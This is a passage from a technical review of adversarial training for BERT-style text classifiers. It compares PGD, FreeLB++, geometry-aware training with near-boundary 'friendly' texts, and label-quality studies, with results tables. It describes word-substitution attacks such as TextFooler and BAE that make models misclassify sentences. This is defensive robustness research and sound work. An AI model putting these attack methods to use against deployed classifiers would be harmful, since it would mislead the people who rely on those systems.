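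They explain this by expanding the adversarial loss. At step t, PGD moves the embeddings by δₜ = αgₜ, where α is the step size and gₜ the gradient. For a small step, the loss rises by about the product of the movement and the gradient, which is δₜ²/α. Over k steps this gives

$$L\Big(\theta,\,x+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\delta_t,\,y\Big)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\delta_t^2$$

Suppose the clean loss is 0.2, the step size is 0.1 and the gradients at two successive steps are 3 and 2. The perturbations are then 0.3 and 0.2, which raise the loss by 0.9 and 0.4, from 0.2 to 1.5.

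The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on clean text. The second is α times the sum of the squared gradients, so it penalises a loss that changes steeply around the text. A larger step size gives this penalty more weight, which is consistent with the rise in robustness and the fall in clean accuracy.

FreeLB averages the loss over its steps, so later perturbations get less weight. With three steps, the weights on the squared perturbations are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which sum to 2, compared with 3 for PGD. Zhu, Liu and colleagues say this is why FreeLB is less robust but easier to train.

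The approximation closely matched the PGD loss in a training run on SST-2. But it assumes small steps and leaves out the usual rescaling of the gradient, so it is least reliable for the large perturbations at which training fails.

Their own method replaces these implicit weights with learned ones, and trains on

$$L\Big(\theta,\,x+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\delta_i,\,y\Big),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1,\quad w_i\geq 0$$

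For each batch, the program generates the perturbations, adjusts the weights w, which all texts share, to raise the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues describe the method as balancing the clean and adversarial terms, but β, which controls that balance most directly, stays fixed. The learned weights instead divide the emphasis among the steps.

The table shows their SST-2 results. TA-VAT, another form of embedding-based training, adapts the perturbation to each token (a word or part of one).

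| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.32% | 8.14% |
| TRADES | 87.19% | 9.46% |
| PGD | 89.11% | 12.96% |
| PGD with learned weights | 88.99% | 16.06% |
| FreeLB | 92.20% | 9.98% |
| FreeLB with learned weights | 91.63% | 15.69% |
| TA-VAT | 91.40% | 11.93% |
| TA-VAT with learned weights | 91.51% | 18.46% |

With PGD, adding the weights meant that the model classified one fewer of the 872 clean sentences correctly, but 27 more withstood TextFooler's attacks. The weighted PGD model was still 3.3 points less accurate on clean text than ordinary BERT, so the weights improved the trade-off without removing it. Weighted TA-VAT came closer to BERT's clean accuracy, falling 0.8 points short. TRADES, which was designed to manage the trade-off, had the lowest clean accuracy and gained little robustness.

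The improvement carried over to only one of three other datasets. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a passage answers a question, the weights raised accuracy under TextFooler for all three methods, by 2.2 to 5.9 points. On IMDb and AG News, a set of news stories, the weights lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because longer texts give an attacker more words to change, but the AG News texts average only 40 words.

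### Limiting perturbation by the model's prediction

These methods limit how far a perturbation goes mainly through the number and size of its steps. As Ding and colleagues argued for images, one limit is unlikely to suit every example. Stopping just before the model's prediction changes gives each text its own limit, based on how far it is from the boundary.

Stopping there has a theoretical justification. Robust error counts a misclassified example once, however far past the boundary it lies. In the earlier linear example, the loss was 2.13 after four steps and 17.00 after ten, but each point counts as one error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who proposed friendly adversarial training for images, used this to prove an upper bound on robust error tighter than one based on the highest loss within the permitted radius. They concluded that robustness need not reduce accuracy. However, a tighter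 bound does not guarantee a lower error, and in the later comparison at each method's best point, their method was more accurate than standard adversarial training but less robust.

Training on examples near the boundary can also reduce robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses adversarial training on hard examples, whose useful signal is weak. It proves that if this signal is smaller than the perturbation, adding more hard examples raises clean accuracy on similar examples but lowers robust accuracy. The theorem concerns perturbations of a fixed size, so it applies less directly to friendly texts, which FADA generates once and does not perturb again.

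No stopping rule can avoid a limit like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' task. If a perturbation stops just short of the boundary of a classifier that relies on the weak features, the average of those features still has the correct sign. A new classifier trained on such examples can keep using the weak features and stay accurate on clean data, but an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can still fool it.

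## Adversarial training that starts from near-boundary text

Training on friendly texts exposes a classifier only to substitutions that stop short of the source model's boundary, but an attacker can go further. Zhu and colleagues therefore perturb the friendly texts again during training, this time by changing their embeddings. Their method, geometry-aware adversarial training (GAT), takes gradient steps from both the clean texts and their friendly versions. It is meant to match the robustness of methods that take many gradient steps while taking far fewer.

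### Why take more gradient steps

GAT builds on FreeLB++, a modified version of FreeLB. FreeLB usually takes three steps, as in the baseline in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), and projects the perturbation back if it grows longer than a limit ε. Li, Xu and colleagues created FreeLB++ in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) by removing the projection and taking more steps.

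Without the projection, the number of steps controls how far the perturbation can go. Each step has length α, so after t steps from the original text

$$\|\delta_t\|\leq\|\delta_{t-1}\|+\alpha\leq\dots\leq t\alpha$$

With steps of 0.02, for example, the perturbation is at most 0.2 long after ten steps and 0.6 after thirty. Li, Xu and colleagues describe a limit of 0.01 as typical. The first step would already exceed that limit, and later steps could only change the perturbation's direction.

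They tested several limits by training BERT on AG News stories. FreeLB's robust accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a limit of 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with no limit, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5%. In their main comparison, FreeLB++ with 30 steps scored 51.5% under TextFooler on AG News, compared with 31.6% for FreeLB. On IMDb, FreeLB++ with ten steps scored 45.3%, compared with 29.4% for FreeLB. Clean accuracy rose slightly on both datasets.

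When Li, Xu and colleagues varied the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at five steps and robust accuracy at 30, and each fell after its peak. They suggest that too many steps produce examples unlike the originals.

Zhu and colleagues saw a similar limit on SST-2. Increasing FreeLB++ from 30 to 50 steps barely changed its robust accuracy under TextFooler, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.0%. Their explanation is that a moderate number of steps brings examples close to the decision boundary, while more steps carry them too far past it. They did not measure where the perturbed examples lay relative to the boundary, and the drop in clean accuracy is only about 12 of the 872 test sentences. On IMDb, clean accuracy was 92.3% with either number of steps.

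Longer steps can also produce a larger perturbation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with two to seven PGD steps. They shortened the steps as the number grew, to keep the maximum total length at about 0.4. Five or six steps gave the best robustness. A few long steps might therefore achieve much of what FreeLB++ does with many short ones, without any friendly texts.

### Splitting the perturbation in two

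GAT divides the perturbation into a large part δₗ, which comes from replacing words, and a small part δₛ, which comes from gradient steps. If X stands for the embeddings of a clean text, the inner problem of adversarial training becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta_l+\delta_s\|\leq\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_l+\delta_s),\,y\big)$$

FADA supplies the first part. With X_f for the embeddings of the friendly text, only the second part remains to be found:

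$$\max_{\|\delta_s\|\leq\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X_f+\delta_s),\,y\big)$$

Starting near the boundary is meant to reduce the number of steps needed to cross it. In the earlier linear example, the point (3, 1) lies 1.6 from the boundary and needs four steps of 0.5, while a friendly version 0.1 away needs only one.

The two maximisation problems are not equivalent, because ε limits the whole perturbation in the first but only the gradient part in the second, where the total can be much longer. FADA also doesn't search for the word changes that raise the loss most. Zhu and colleagues chose FADA because their experiment with restored texts suggested that word changes of this size do not harm clean accuracy.

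The saving is also less certain for text than for the linear point, because a friendly text may not be close, in embedding space, to the decision boundary of the model being trained.

### Three losses for each text

GAT trains on the sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{CE}(X,Y,\theta)+L_{CE}(\tilde X,Y,\theta)+L_{CE}(\tilde X_f,Y,\theta)$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single text is the −ln p used earlier. Y stands for the original labels, and a tilde marks embeddings perturbed by gradient steps. The first loss is for the clean text, the second for its perturbed version and the third for the perturbed version of its friendly text.

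Suppose that, partway through training, a model gives the invented film review from earlier a 0.97 probability of being positive. Gradient steps that start from the original wording lower the probability to 0.90, and steps that start from the friendly wording lower it to 0.45. The losses for these three probabilities are 0.03, 0.11 and 0.80, so the friendly text contributes about 85% of the total and has the most influence on the next update.

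In this example, the perturbed friendly text has crossed the decision boundary of the model being trained. This can happen because GAT's gradient steps don't stop when the prediction changes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work add a rule to stop them at that point.

When the attack needs only one substitution, the friendly text is the original, so the second and third losses both apply to perturbed copies of the clean text. GAT then becomes ordinary adversarial training with extra weight on the perturbed examples. This could be common with sentences as short as those in SST-2.

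### Regenerating the friendly texts or reusing them

Zhu and colleagues describe an ideal version of GAT that keeps the friendly texts up to date:

1. Take a batch of clean texts.
2. Attack each one using the current model, and restore the last changed word.
3. Apply gradient steps to both the clean and the friendly texts.
4. Update the model on the two perturbed versions, and go on to the next batch.

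In their experiments, they instead generated the friendly texts once, before training, and reused them in every epoch (pass through the training set). They also added the loss on clean text, which the ideal version leaves out. They acknowledge that fixed texts may stop working as the boundary moves, but say that regenerating them would take too much computation.

Yoo and Qi (2021) explain in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that regenerating text for every batch is impractical because it takes too much GPU memory. Word-substitution attacks often rely on other neural networks, such as the one TextFooler uses to compare sentence meanings. That network can take up to nine gigabytes, in addition to the large amount needed to train a BERT model.

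Their own method, A2T, compromises by generating new attacked texts before each epoch, but only enough to equal 20% of the training set. On IMDb, this share gave a more robust model than larger shares did. Researchers could refresh friendly texts in the same way, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

### The steps saved and the cost of the attack

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each text in each epoch. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues note that a method with K gradient steps needs K of each. The table applies this rule to GAT's three losses.

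| Training method | Forward-backward passes per text per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 30 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 50 |
| GAT with FGM | 4 |
| GAT with FreeLB++, 10 steps | 21 |
| GAT with FreeLB++, 30 steps | 61 |

FGM, the one-step method, needs one pass to find the gradient and another to train on the perturbed text. GAT with FGM does this for both the clean and the friendly text. This takes four passes in total, because the pass that finds the clean text's gradient also gives its loss. With FreeLB++, GAT runs the full number of steps twice and adds a pass for the clean loss. The 30-step version therefore needs more passes than FreeLB++ alone with 50 steps, and only the other two versions of GAT use less computation than 50-step FreeLB++.

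Over the ten epochs that Zhu and colleagues used, GAT with FGM would need about 31 million fewer passes than FreeLB++ with 50 steps on the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2. But GAT also needs compute for the attack. TextFooler made about 73 queries per test sentence when attacking BERT, so attacking the training set at the same rate would take about 4.9 million queries. Each query is only a forward pass, but the attack also has to run its sentence-comparison network.

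The balance is less favourable on IMDb. The same calculation gives a saving of 11.5 million passes, but the attack would need about 17.9 million queries because the reviews are longer. Yoo and Qi measured 17,268 seconds for TextFooler to attack 1,000 IMDb reviews. At that rate, attacking the 25,000 training reviews would take about 120 hours, or about 42 hours with A2T's faster attack. These estimates are probably too high for GAT, since Zhu and colleagues cut reviews to a shorter length. The attack only has to run once, because later training runs can reuse its texts.

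Counts of passes also overstate differences in running time. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, timed several methods on SST-2 using RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. With five steps, FreeLB took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD took 6.3 times as long. Even so, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports dropping FreeLB when moving to a larger model because of its repeated passes.

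Defences that need less computation may also compete with gradient training. Wang and Lin tested temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by 10 during training and adds about 10% to the running time. With BERT on SST-2, it scored 41.6% under TextFooler, compared with 8.6% for FreeLB and 6.6% for ordinary training. They used TextFooler's default settings, whereas Zhu and colleagues limited how many words it could change, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. Wang and Lin did not test GAT.

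### Results on film reviews

The table shows the results that Zhu and colleagues report for BERT. The number after FreeLB++ is the number of gradient steps.

| Training method | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 under TextFooler | IMDb clean accuracy | IMDb under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 32.8% | 91.2% | 30.7% |
| ADA | 92.2% | 46.7% | 91.4% | 34.6% |
| FreeLB | 93.1% | 42.7% | 91.3% | 34.6% |
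| FreeLB++10 | 93.3% | 41.9% | 92.1% | 39.5% |
| FreeLB++30 | 93.4% | 45.6% | 92.3% | 49.8% |
| FreeLB++50 | 92.0% | 45.5% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| GAT with FGM | 92.8% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.3% |
| GAT with FreeLB++10 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 92.0% | 50.7% |
| GAT with FreeLB++30 | 92.7% | 52.5% | 92.4% | 59.0% |

With the same number of gradient steps, GAT was 7 to 11 points more robust than FreeLB++ alone. Every version of GAT also gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training.

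Some of the differences on SST-2 are too small to rank the methods. If the researchers attacked all 872 test sentences, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{872}}\approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. For the difference between two such results it is about 2.4 points, treating them as independent, so a gap of less than about 4.7 points could easily be due to chance. All the models faced the same sentences, which probably makes the true uncertainty smaller, but calculating it would require each model's result on each sentence. Nor does the standard error include variation between training runs.

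GAT with 30 steps beat FreeLB++50 by 7.0 points on SST-2 and ADA by 5.8, both more than this threshold. GAT with FGM beat FreeLB++50 by only 0.3 points, or about three sentences. This is better described as a tie, though Zhu and colleagues say it exceeds FreeLB++50. A tie would still be useful, since GAT with FGM needs about a twelfth as many passes.

The IMDb gains are larger but do not rise steadily with the number of gradient steps. GAT with FGM takes one step and scored 58.3%, while GAT with FreeLB++ scored 50.7% with ten steps and 59.0% with thirty. The ten-step version was also the weakest of the three under TextBugger and BAE. Zhu and colleagues say the FGM result needs further study. One possible explanation is that FGM's single step was longer than ten FreeLB++ steps combined, but they do not give the step lengths for these runs.

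### Testing the two parts separately

To separate the effect of friendly texts from that of gradient training, Zhu and colleagues trained nine models on SST-2 and attacked them with TextBugger. Each cell shows robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Added texts | No gradient steps | FGM | FreeLB++30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% (92.4%) | 39.6% (92.5%) | 47.4% (93.4%) |
| ADA | 42.0% (92.2%) | 42.7% (91.3%) | 51.5% (90.9%) |
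| FADA | 44.4% (92.7%) | 49.0% (92.8%) | 53.8% (92.7%) |

Friendly texts alone raised robust accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 3.5 for crossed texts. The 5.9-point gain is about two and a half times its standard error. The 2.4-point difference between the two gains is about equal to its standard error, so it is weak evidence that restoring the last word made the model more robust.

Zhu and colleagues say that friendly texts let training start one step before the end. If so, the texts should help most when there are few gradient steps, and the FGM results fit this. One step added 4.6 points to the model with friendly texts, 1.1 to the model with no added texts and 0.7 to the model with crossed texts. With thirty steps, all three models gained between 8.9 and 9.5 points. At that number of steps, the friendly texts and the gradient training seem to contribute independently.

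Friendly and crossed texts differ most clearly in their effect on clean accuracy. With FreeLB++30, the model trained on friendly texts was 92.7% accurate on clean sentences, compared with 90.9% for the model trained on crossed texts. A likely reason is that crossed texts start on the wrong side of the source model's boundary, and thirty further steps move them deeper into the wrong class. But the 1.8-point gap is about 16 sentences, or 1.4 standard errors, so this comparison also needs repeating.

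Adding friendly texts improved clean accuracy without gradient steps and with FGM, but lowered it from 93.4% to 92.7% with FreeLB++30. Zhu and colleagues' statement that FADA improves clean accuracy is therefore true of only some of their results.

The experiment does not control for FADA's extra training. The added texts give the models more examples per epoch and expose them to replacement words that an attacker might use. Adding second copies of the clean texts instead, or the random-synonym texts suggested earlier, would show how much of the gain depends on stopping near the boundary.

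### Crossed text alongside clean text

When the training set also included clean sentences, crossed text had little effect on clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that ADA lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on SST-2, or about two sentences, and raised it by 0.2 points on IMDb. Li, Xu and colleagues measured losses of 0.1 points on AG News and 0.2 on IMDb. In their tests, ADA roughly doubled robust accuracy under TextFooler, from 19.1% to 38.6% on AG News and from 10.3% to 19.0% on IMDb.

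Training on text that has crossed the boundary can raise or lower accuracy, and this seems to depend partly on how the attack chooses replacement words. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on four datasets with A2T, which takes replacements from a list of near-synonyms, and with a variant that takes replacements from a language model. A2T raised clean accuracy on three of the datasets, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDb. The variant lowered it on all four, to 93.05% on IMDb. Both methods train on text that has crossed the boundary, so crossing alone does not explain the difference. Yoo and Qi attribute the variant's lower accuracy to the language model's replacements changing a text's meaning.

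Texts that cross the decision boundary can improve clean accuracy when combined with gradient training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues added TextFooler's altered sentences to the SST-2 training set for their version of PGD with learned weights. Clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.7%, and robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5%. By contrast, clean accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues combined ADA with FreeLB++.

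Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that much of their gain in robustness came from showing the model the attacker's vocabulary, since many attacks draw on the same replacement words. Li, Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect on AG News, where three other defences scored 11 to 16 points higher under TextFooler when they trained with the attacker's own synonym list.

ADA's results on SST-2 also depend on the attack. ADA raised robust accuracy by 13.9 points under TextFooler, but by only 3.5 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BAE. This suggests that the attack Zhu and colleagues left unnamed may have been TextFooler. If so, their choice of TextBugger for the nine-model comparison matters, because under TextFooler ADA scored 46.7%, slightly above GAT with FGM at 45.8%. They give no TextFooler result for FADA without gradient steps.

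### Other attacks and other models

GAT's advantage varied with the attack. Under BAE on SST-2, GAT scored 48.3% with FreeLB++10, but 46.1% with FreeLB++30 and 45.5% with FGM, both slightly below ordinary FreeLB's 46.7%. Zhu and colleagues also tried the particle-swarm attack described earlier and FastGA, a faster genetic search. Both attacks work with groups of altered texts.

| Training method | Under particle-swarm attack | Under FastGA |
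|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 39.2% |
| ADA | 31.4% | 43.2% |
| FreeLB++50 | 38.4% | 49.2% |
| GAT with FGM | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| GAT with FreeLB++10 | 34.5% | 51.0% |
| GAT with FreeLB++30 | 39.7% | 53.7% |

Under the particle-swarm attack, FreeLB++50 beat GAT with FGM by 8.5 points, far more than sampling error would explain. So a single gradient step from a friendly text cannot always replace fifty steps from a clean one. Part of the reason may be that the particle-swarm attack takes its replacement words from HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, and friendly texts made with another attack may not contain those words. FreeLB++ perturbs embeddings without using a word list.

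Results for other models were also mixed. With RoBERTa on SST-2, GAT with FGM raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 38.8% to 47.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.4%. That 1.6-point loss, about 14 sentences, is within sampling error. GAT with FreeLB++30 scored 52.1% under TextFooler and 93.2% on clean sentences.

GAT with FGM, which takes one step, had little effect on DeBERTa, another improved version of BERT. Robust accuracy rose from 53.7% to 54.6% under TextFooler and fell from 49.8% to 48.9% under BAE. With thirty steps, robust accuracy under TextFooler reached 60.4%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 94.7%. Without a defence, DeBERTa was about as robust under TextFooler as BERT with the strongest version of GAT, and it was 1.9 points more accurate on clean sentences.

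## Which label a near-boundary text should carry

FADA gives every friendly text the label of the sentence it came from. The source model also predicts that label, because restoring the last changed word makes its prediction correct again. A person might label the text differently, since the earlier substitutions remain and may have changed its meaning.

### The model's boundary and the reader's

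Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, treat a boundary as a division of all possible texts among the labels. A model's boundary divides texts by its predictions, while the true boundary divides them by their correct labels. For a film review, the correct label is the one careful readers would give. The true boundary is then blurrier than the model's, because readers disagree about some reviews.

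Suppose someone alters the invented review "A touching story with brilliant acting and a satisfying ending", which is labeled "positive". The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Source model's label | Reader's label | Altered text | Does "positive" still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | "A poignant story with dazzling acting and a satisfying ending" | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | "A poignant story with dazzling acting and a gratifying ending" | Yes |
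| Positive | Negative | "A mawkish story with showy acting and a tiresome ending" | No |
| Unsure | Unsure | "A sentimental story with passable acting and a tidy ending" | Only partly |

FADA is meant to produce texts that both the model and the reader still classify as positive, and ADA is meant to produce texts that fool only the model. The original label is right for both. If only the reader's judgement has changed, the original label trains a model to ignore a difference that matters. If the text is ambiguous to both the model and the reader, the original label implies more certainty than any reader would have. FADA cannot detect these last two problems because it relies on the source model and any automatic similarity checks in the attack.

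A perturbation can also change both the model's prediction and the label a reader would give. The attack then counts as a success even though the model has made no mistake. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would probably agree with the new label.

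Restoring one word does not restore this sentence's positive meaning. If "motorbike" was the last substitution, undoing it gives the friendly version, "a baffling and surprisingly sappy ride". BERT would label it positive again, and FADA would add it to the training set as a positive example.

Undoing the last substitution fully restores the meaning only if the other substitutions left it intact, which is unlikely with TextFooler. It chooses the last substitute for closeness in meaning and the others for their effect on the classifier. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, note that this generally makes the last substitution weaker than the others. FADA therefore tends to undo the weakest substitution and keep the stronger ones.

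### Whether readers keep the original label

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they reported that it preserved a text's meaning and the class people would give it. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that texts from most attacks fooled the classifier but did not properly preserve the original label. Three other studies asked people about meaning or labels and got different results.

Morris and colleagues showed judges the original and altered texts and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. Both averages were below 4 ("agree"), which Morris and colleagues set as the minimum for an acceptable change.

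They then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and adding a grammar checker. On film-review sentences, the average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The original attack produced 7,382 altered texts from 9,595 training sentences, and the strict one 825. With the strict attack, FADA could therefore make new texts from fewer than 9% of the sentences, and from even fewer once single-word attacks are excluded.

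Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers rate single substitutions instead of whole texts. They collected 100 substitutions from each of four attacks and showed each one within a short stretch of its surrounding text. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, and 3% for BAE.

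They counted an attacked text as valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words, then

$$P(\text{valid})\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(i)\,q^{i}$$

By this estimate, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's preserve the meaning. By the same reasoning, if q is 0.24, an attacked text with three substitutions has a 1.4% chance of being valid, and the friendly text made by restoring one word has a 5.8% chance. The formula assumes that all substitutions are equally likely to be acceptable. If the last one is usually the mildest, undoing it helps less.

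However, a change in meaning does not always change the label. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" makes a sentence absurd without making it negative. For a training set, it is more useful to know which label a reader would choose. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to label reviews as positive or negative, whereas Morris and colleagues' study had ten judges. Each participant labelled five original and five altered reviews of up to 50 words, without knowing which were altered. The altered reviews came from nine attacks on classifiers trained on film and service reviews.

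| Attack | Method | Readers who gave the original label |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8% |
| IGA | Genetic search | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% |
| FastGA | Genetic search | 84.2% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Substitutes from a language model | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | Group search | 63.5% |
| BAE | Substitutes from a language model | 55.4% |
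| CLARE | Substitutes from a language model | 55.4% |

Readers were significantly less likely to give the original label to text perturbed by PWWS or any of the four attacks below it in the table. This group includes all three attacks that take substitutes from a language model, which supports Yoo and Qi's explanation of why training on such substitutes lowered clean accuracy.

Texts altered by TextFooler kept their labels almost as often as unaltered texts, even though readers rated them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. So, at least for sentiment, Jin and colleagues' claim about human labels has held up better than their claim about meaning. If Zhu and colleagues generated their friendly texts with TextFooler, most of the labels are probably right, but if they used BAE, many would be doubtful.

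Agreement with the original label can fall to near 50% because edits reversed the sentiment of some texts or because they made some texts unclear. Assuming readers agree with the label of a clear text 88.8% of the time, as they did with the originals, BAE's 55.4% would result if 43% of its texts had reversed their sentiment, or if 86% had become so unclear that readers guessed. A reversed text should carry the opposite label, and an unclear text a less certain one. Dyrmishi and colleagues collected about 3,780 label judgements on more than 3,000 texts, so most texts had too few judgements to distinguish the two cases. Readers rated altered texts as less clear than originals (2.60 against 3.44 out of 4), which suggests that some of the disagreement came from confusion.

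The study also found no linear relationship between the number of changed words and whether readers kept the original label. This comparison is across different texts, so it does not test the effect of restoring a word within one text. But it gives little reason to expect that one fewer substitution would make readers much more likely to keep the original label.

### Changing the label on purpose

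Another way to make near-boundary texts is to change the meaning deliberately and give the result a new label. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset make small edits to its test examples that usually change the correct label. They call the edited versions of an example a contrast set. One negative IMDb review became positive through edits such as changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious".

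The editors work without looking at a model's predictions, so their examples do not target one model's weaknesses. Word-substitution attacks, by contrast, try to change the model's prediction without changing the label a reader would give the text.

Gardner and colleagues edited 488 IMDb reviews in this way. BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and it classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. People did almost equally well on original and edited reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited ones were not simply harder to read. A low score shows that a model's boundary is wrong near some texts, but the boundary could still be wrong when the score is high, because no contrast set covers every possible edit.

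In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits for training. They asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected the revisions and rejected about 2%. Adding such revisions to a training set is called counterfactual augmentation.

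The method works by making irrelevant words uninformative. Words such as "romantic" and "horror" had predicted sentiment in the original reviews. Workers kept these words when they revised a review, so the words appeared equally often with both labels in the combined data. A classifier then had to rely more on the words the workers had changed.

These are the results for BERT:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
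|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |

With the number of reviews held equal, replacing half of the originals with revisions lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points and raised it on revised ones by 9.0. It also raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 80.0% to 85.1% and on Yelp reviews from 85.3% to 89.4%.

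BERT trained only on revised reviews was 80.4% accurate on original ones, compared with the 15% that Zhu and colleagues measured after training only on crossed texts. The datasets and edits differ, but the contrast fits the earlier explanation of the 15% result, since the cues in a revised review match its new label.

Writing revisions by hand is slow; workers in Kaushik and colleagues' pilot studies took about five minutes per review. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write them instead. They allowed larger edits than the crowd workers had made because they considered minimal edits too simple and repetitive. Training on these revisions improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human revisions.

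Gardner and colleagues doubted in 2020 that a program could reliably move texts across the true boundary, because it would usually need a model that could already do the task. Language models have since become much better at tasks such as judging a review's sentiment. But a language model's label reflects that model's own boundary, so someone still has to check that readers would put the boundary in the same place.

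### Training a model to ignore too much

FADA puts a sentence and its altered version on the same side of the new model's boundary, while counterfactual augmentation puts them on opposite sides. A model trained only to keep its predictions the same may stop responding to changes that should alter them.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this with two attacks. The first replaces words with synonyms and succeeds if the model's prediction changes. The second replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. For example, BERT classified two questions about "the difference between" analog and digital systems as duplicates. When the researchers changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

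The table shows results for BERT on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The SAFER method randomly replaces words with listed synonyms throughout training. Lower attack success rates are better.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
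| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made the model much harder to fool with synonyms but more likely to miss a change that reversed the meaning. With RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose further, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Clean accuracy barely changed for BERT, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

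A2T, which trains on attacked texts, did not have this side effect with BERT and had only a slight one with RoBERTa. On a second task, identifying duplicate questions, it lowered the antonym attack's success rate against BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%. A2T may do better than SAFER because it stops changing words once the model makes a mistake, while SAFER's random replacements can affect any word that has a listed synonym. FADA also stops early and changes one word fewer than A2T, so its risk is probably closer to A2T's than to SAFER's. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, because they used only attacks meant to preserve the label.

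Balanced adversarial training uses both kinds of change. Besides the ordinary loss, one version minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_{\text{syn}})+m-d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\big)$$

where d is the distance between two texts in the model's internal space, x_syn and x_ant are versions of x with synonyms and with an antonym, and m is the required gap between the two distances. With m = 1 and distances of 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces it by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away. This gave the best result against antonyms, but the model was easier to fool with synonyms than after SAFER.

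Chen and colleagues studied only tasks with pairs of sentences, where replacing a word with its antonym is likely to change the relationship between the sentences. Even in these tasks, some antonyms leave the correct label unchanged, so some of the predictions counted as successful attacks were correct. The results show that the side effect can occur, but not how large it would be for film reviews.

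### Labels with mixed probabilities

A text that leaves readers undecided between two labels fits neither well. A soft label gives each class a probability, such as 75% positive and 25% negative. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime*, generate new texts near a classifier's boundary and give them soft labels.

1. Train an encoder, which turns a sentence into a numerical representation z, together with a classifier that predicts the class from z.
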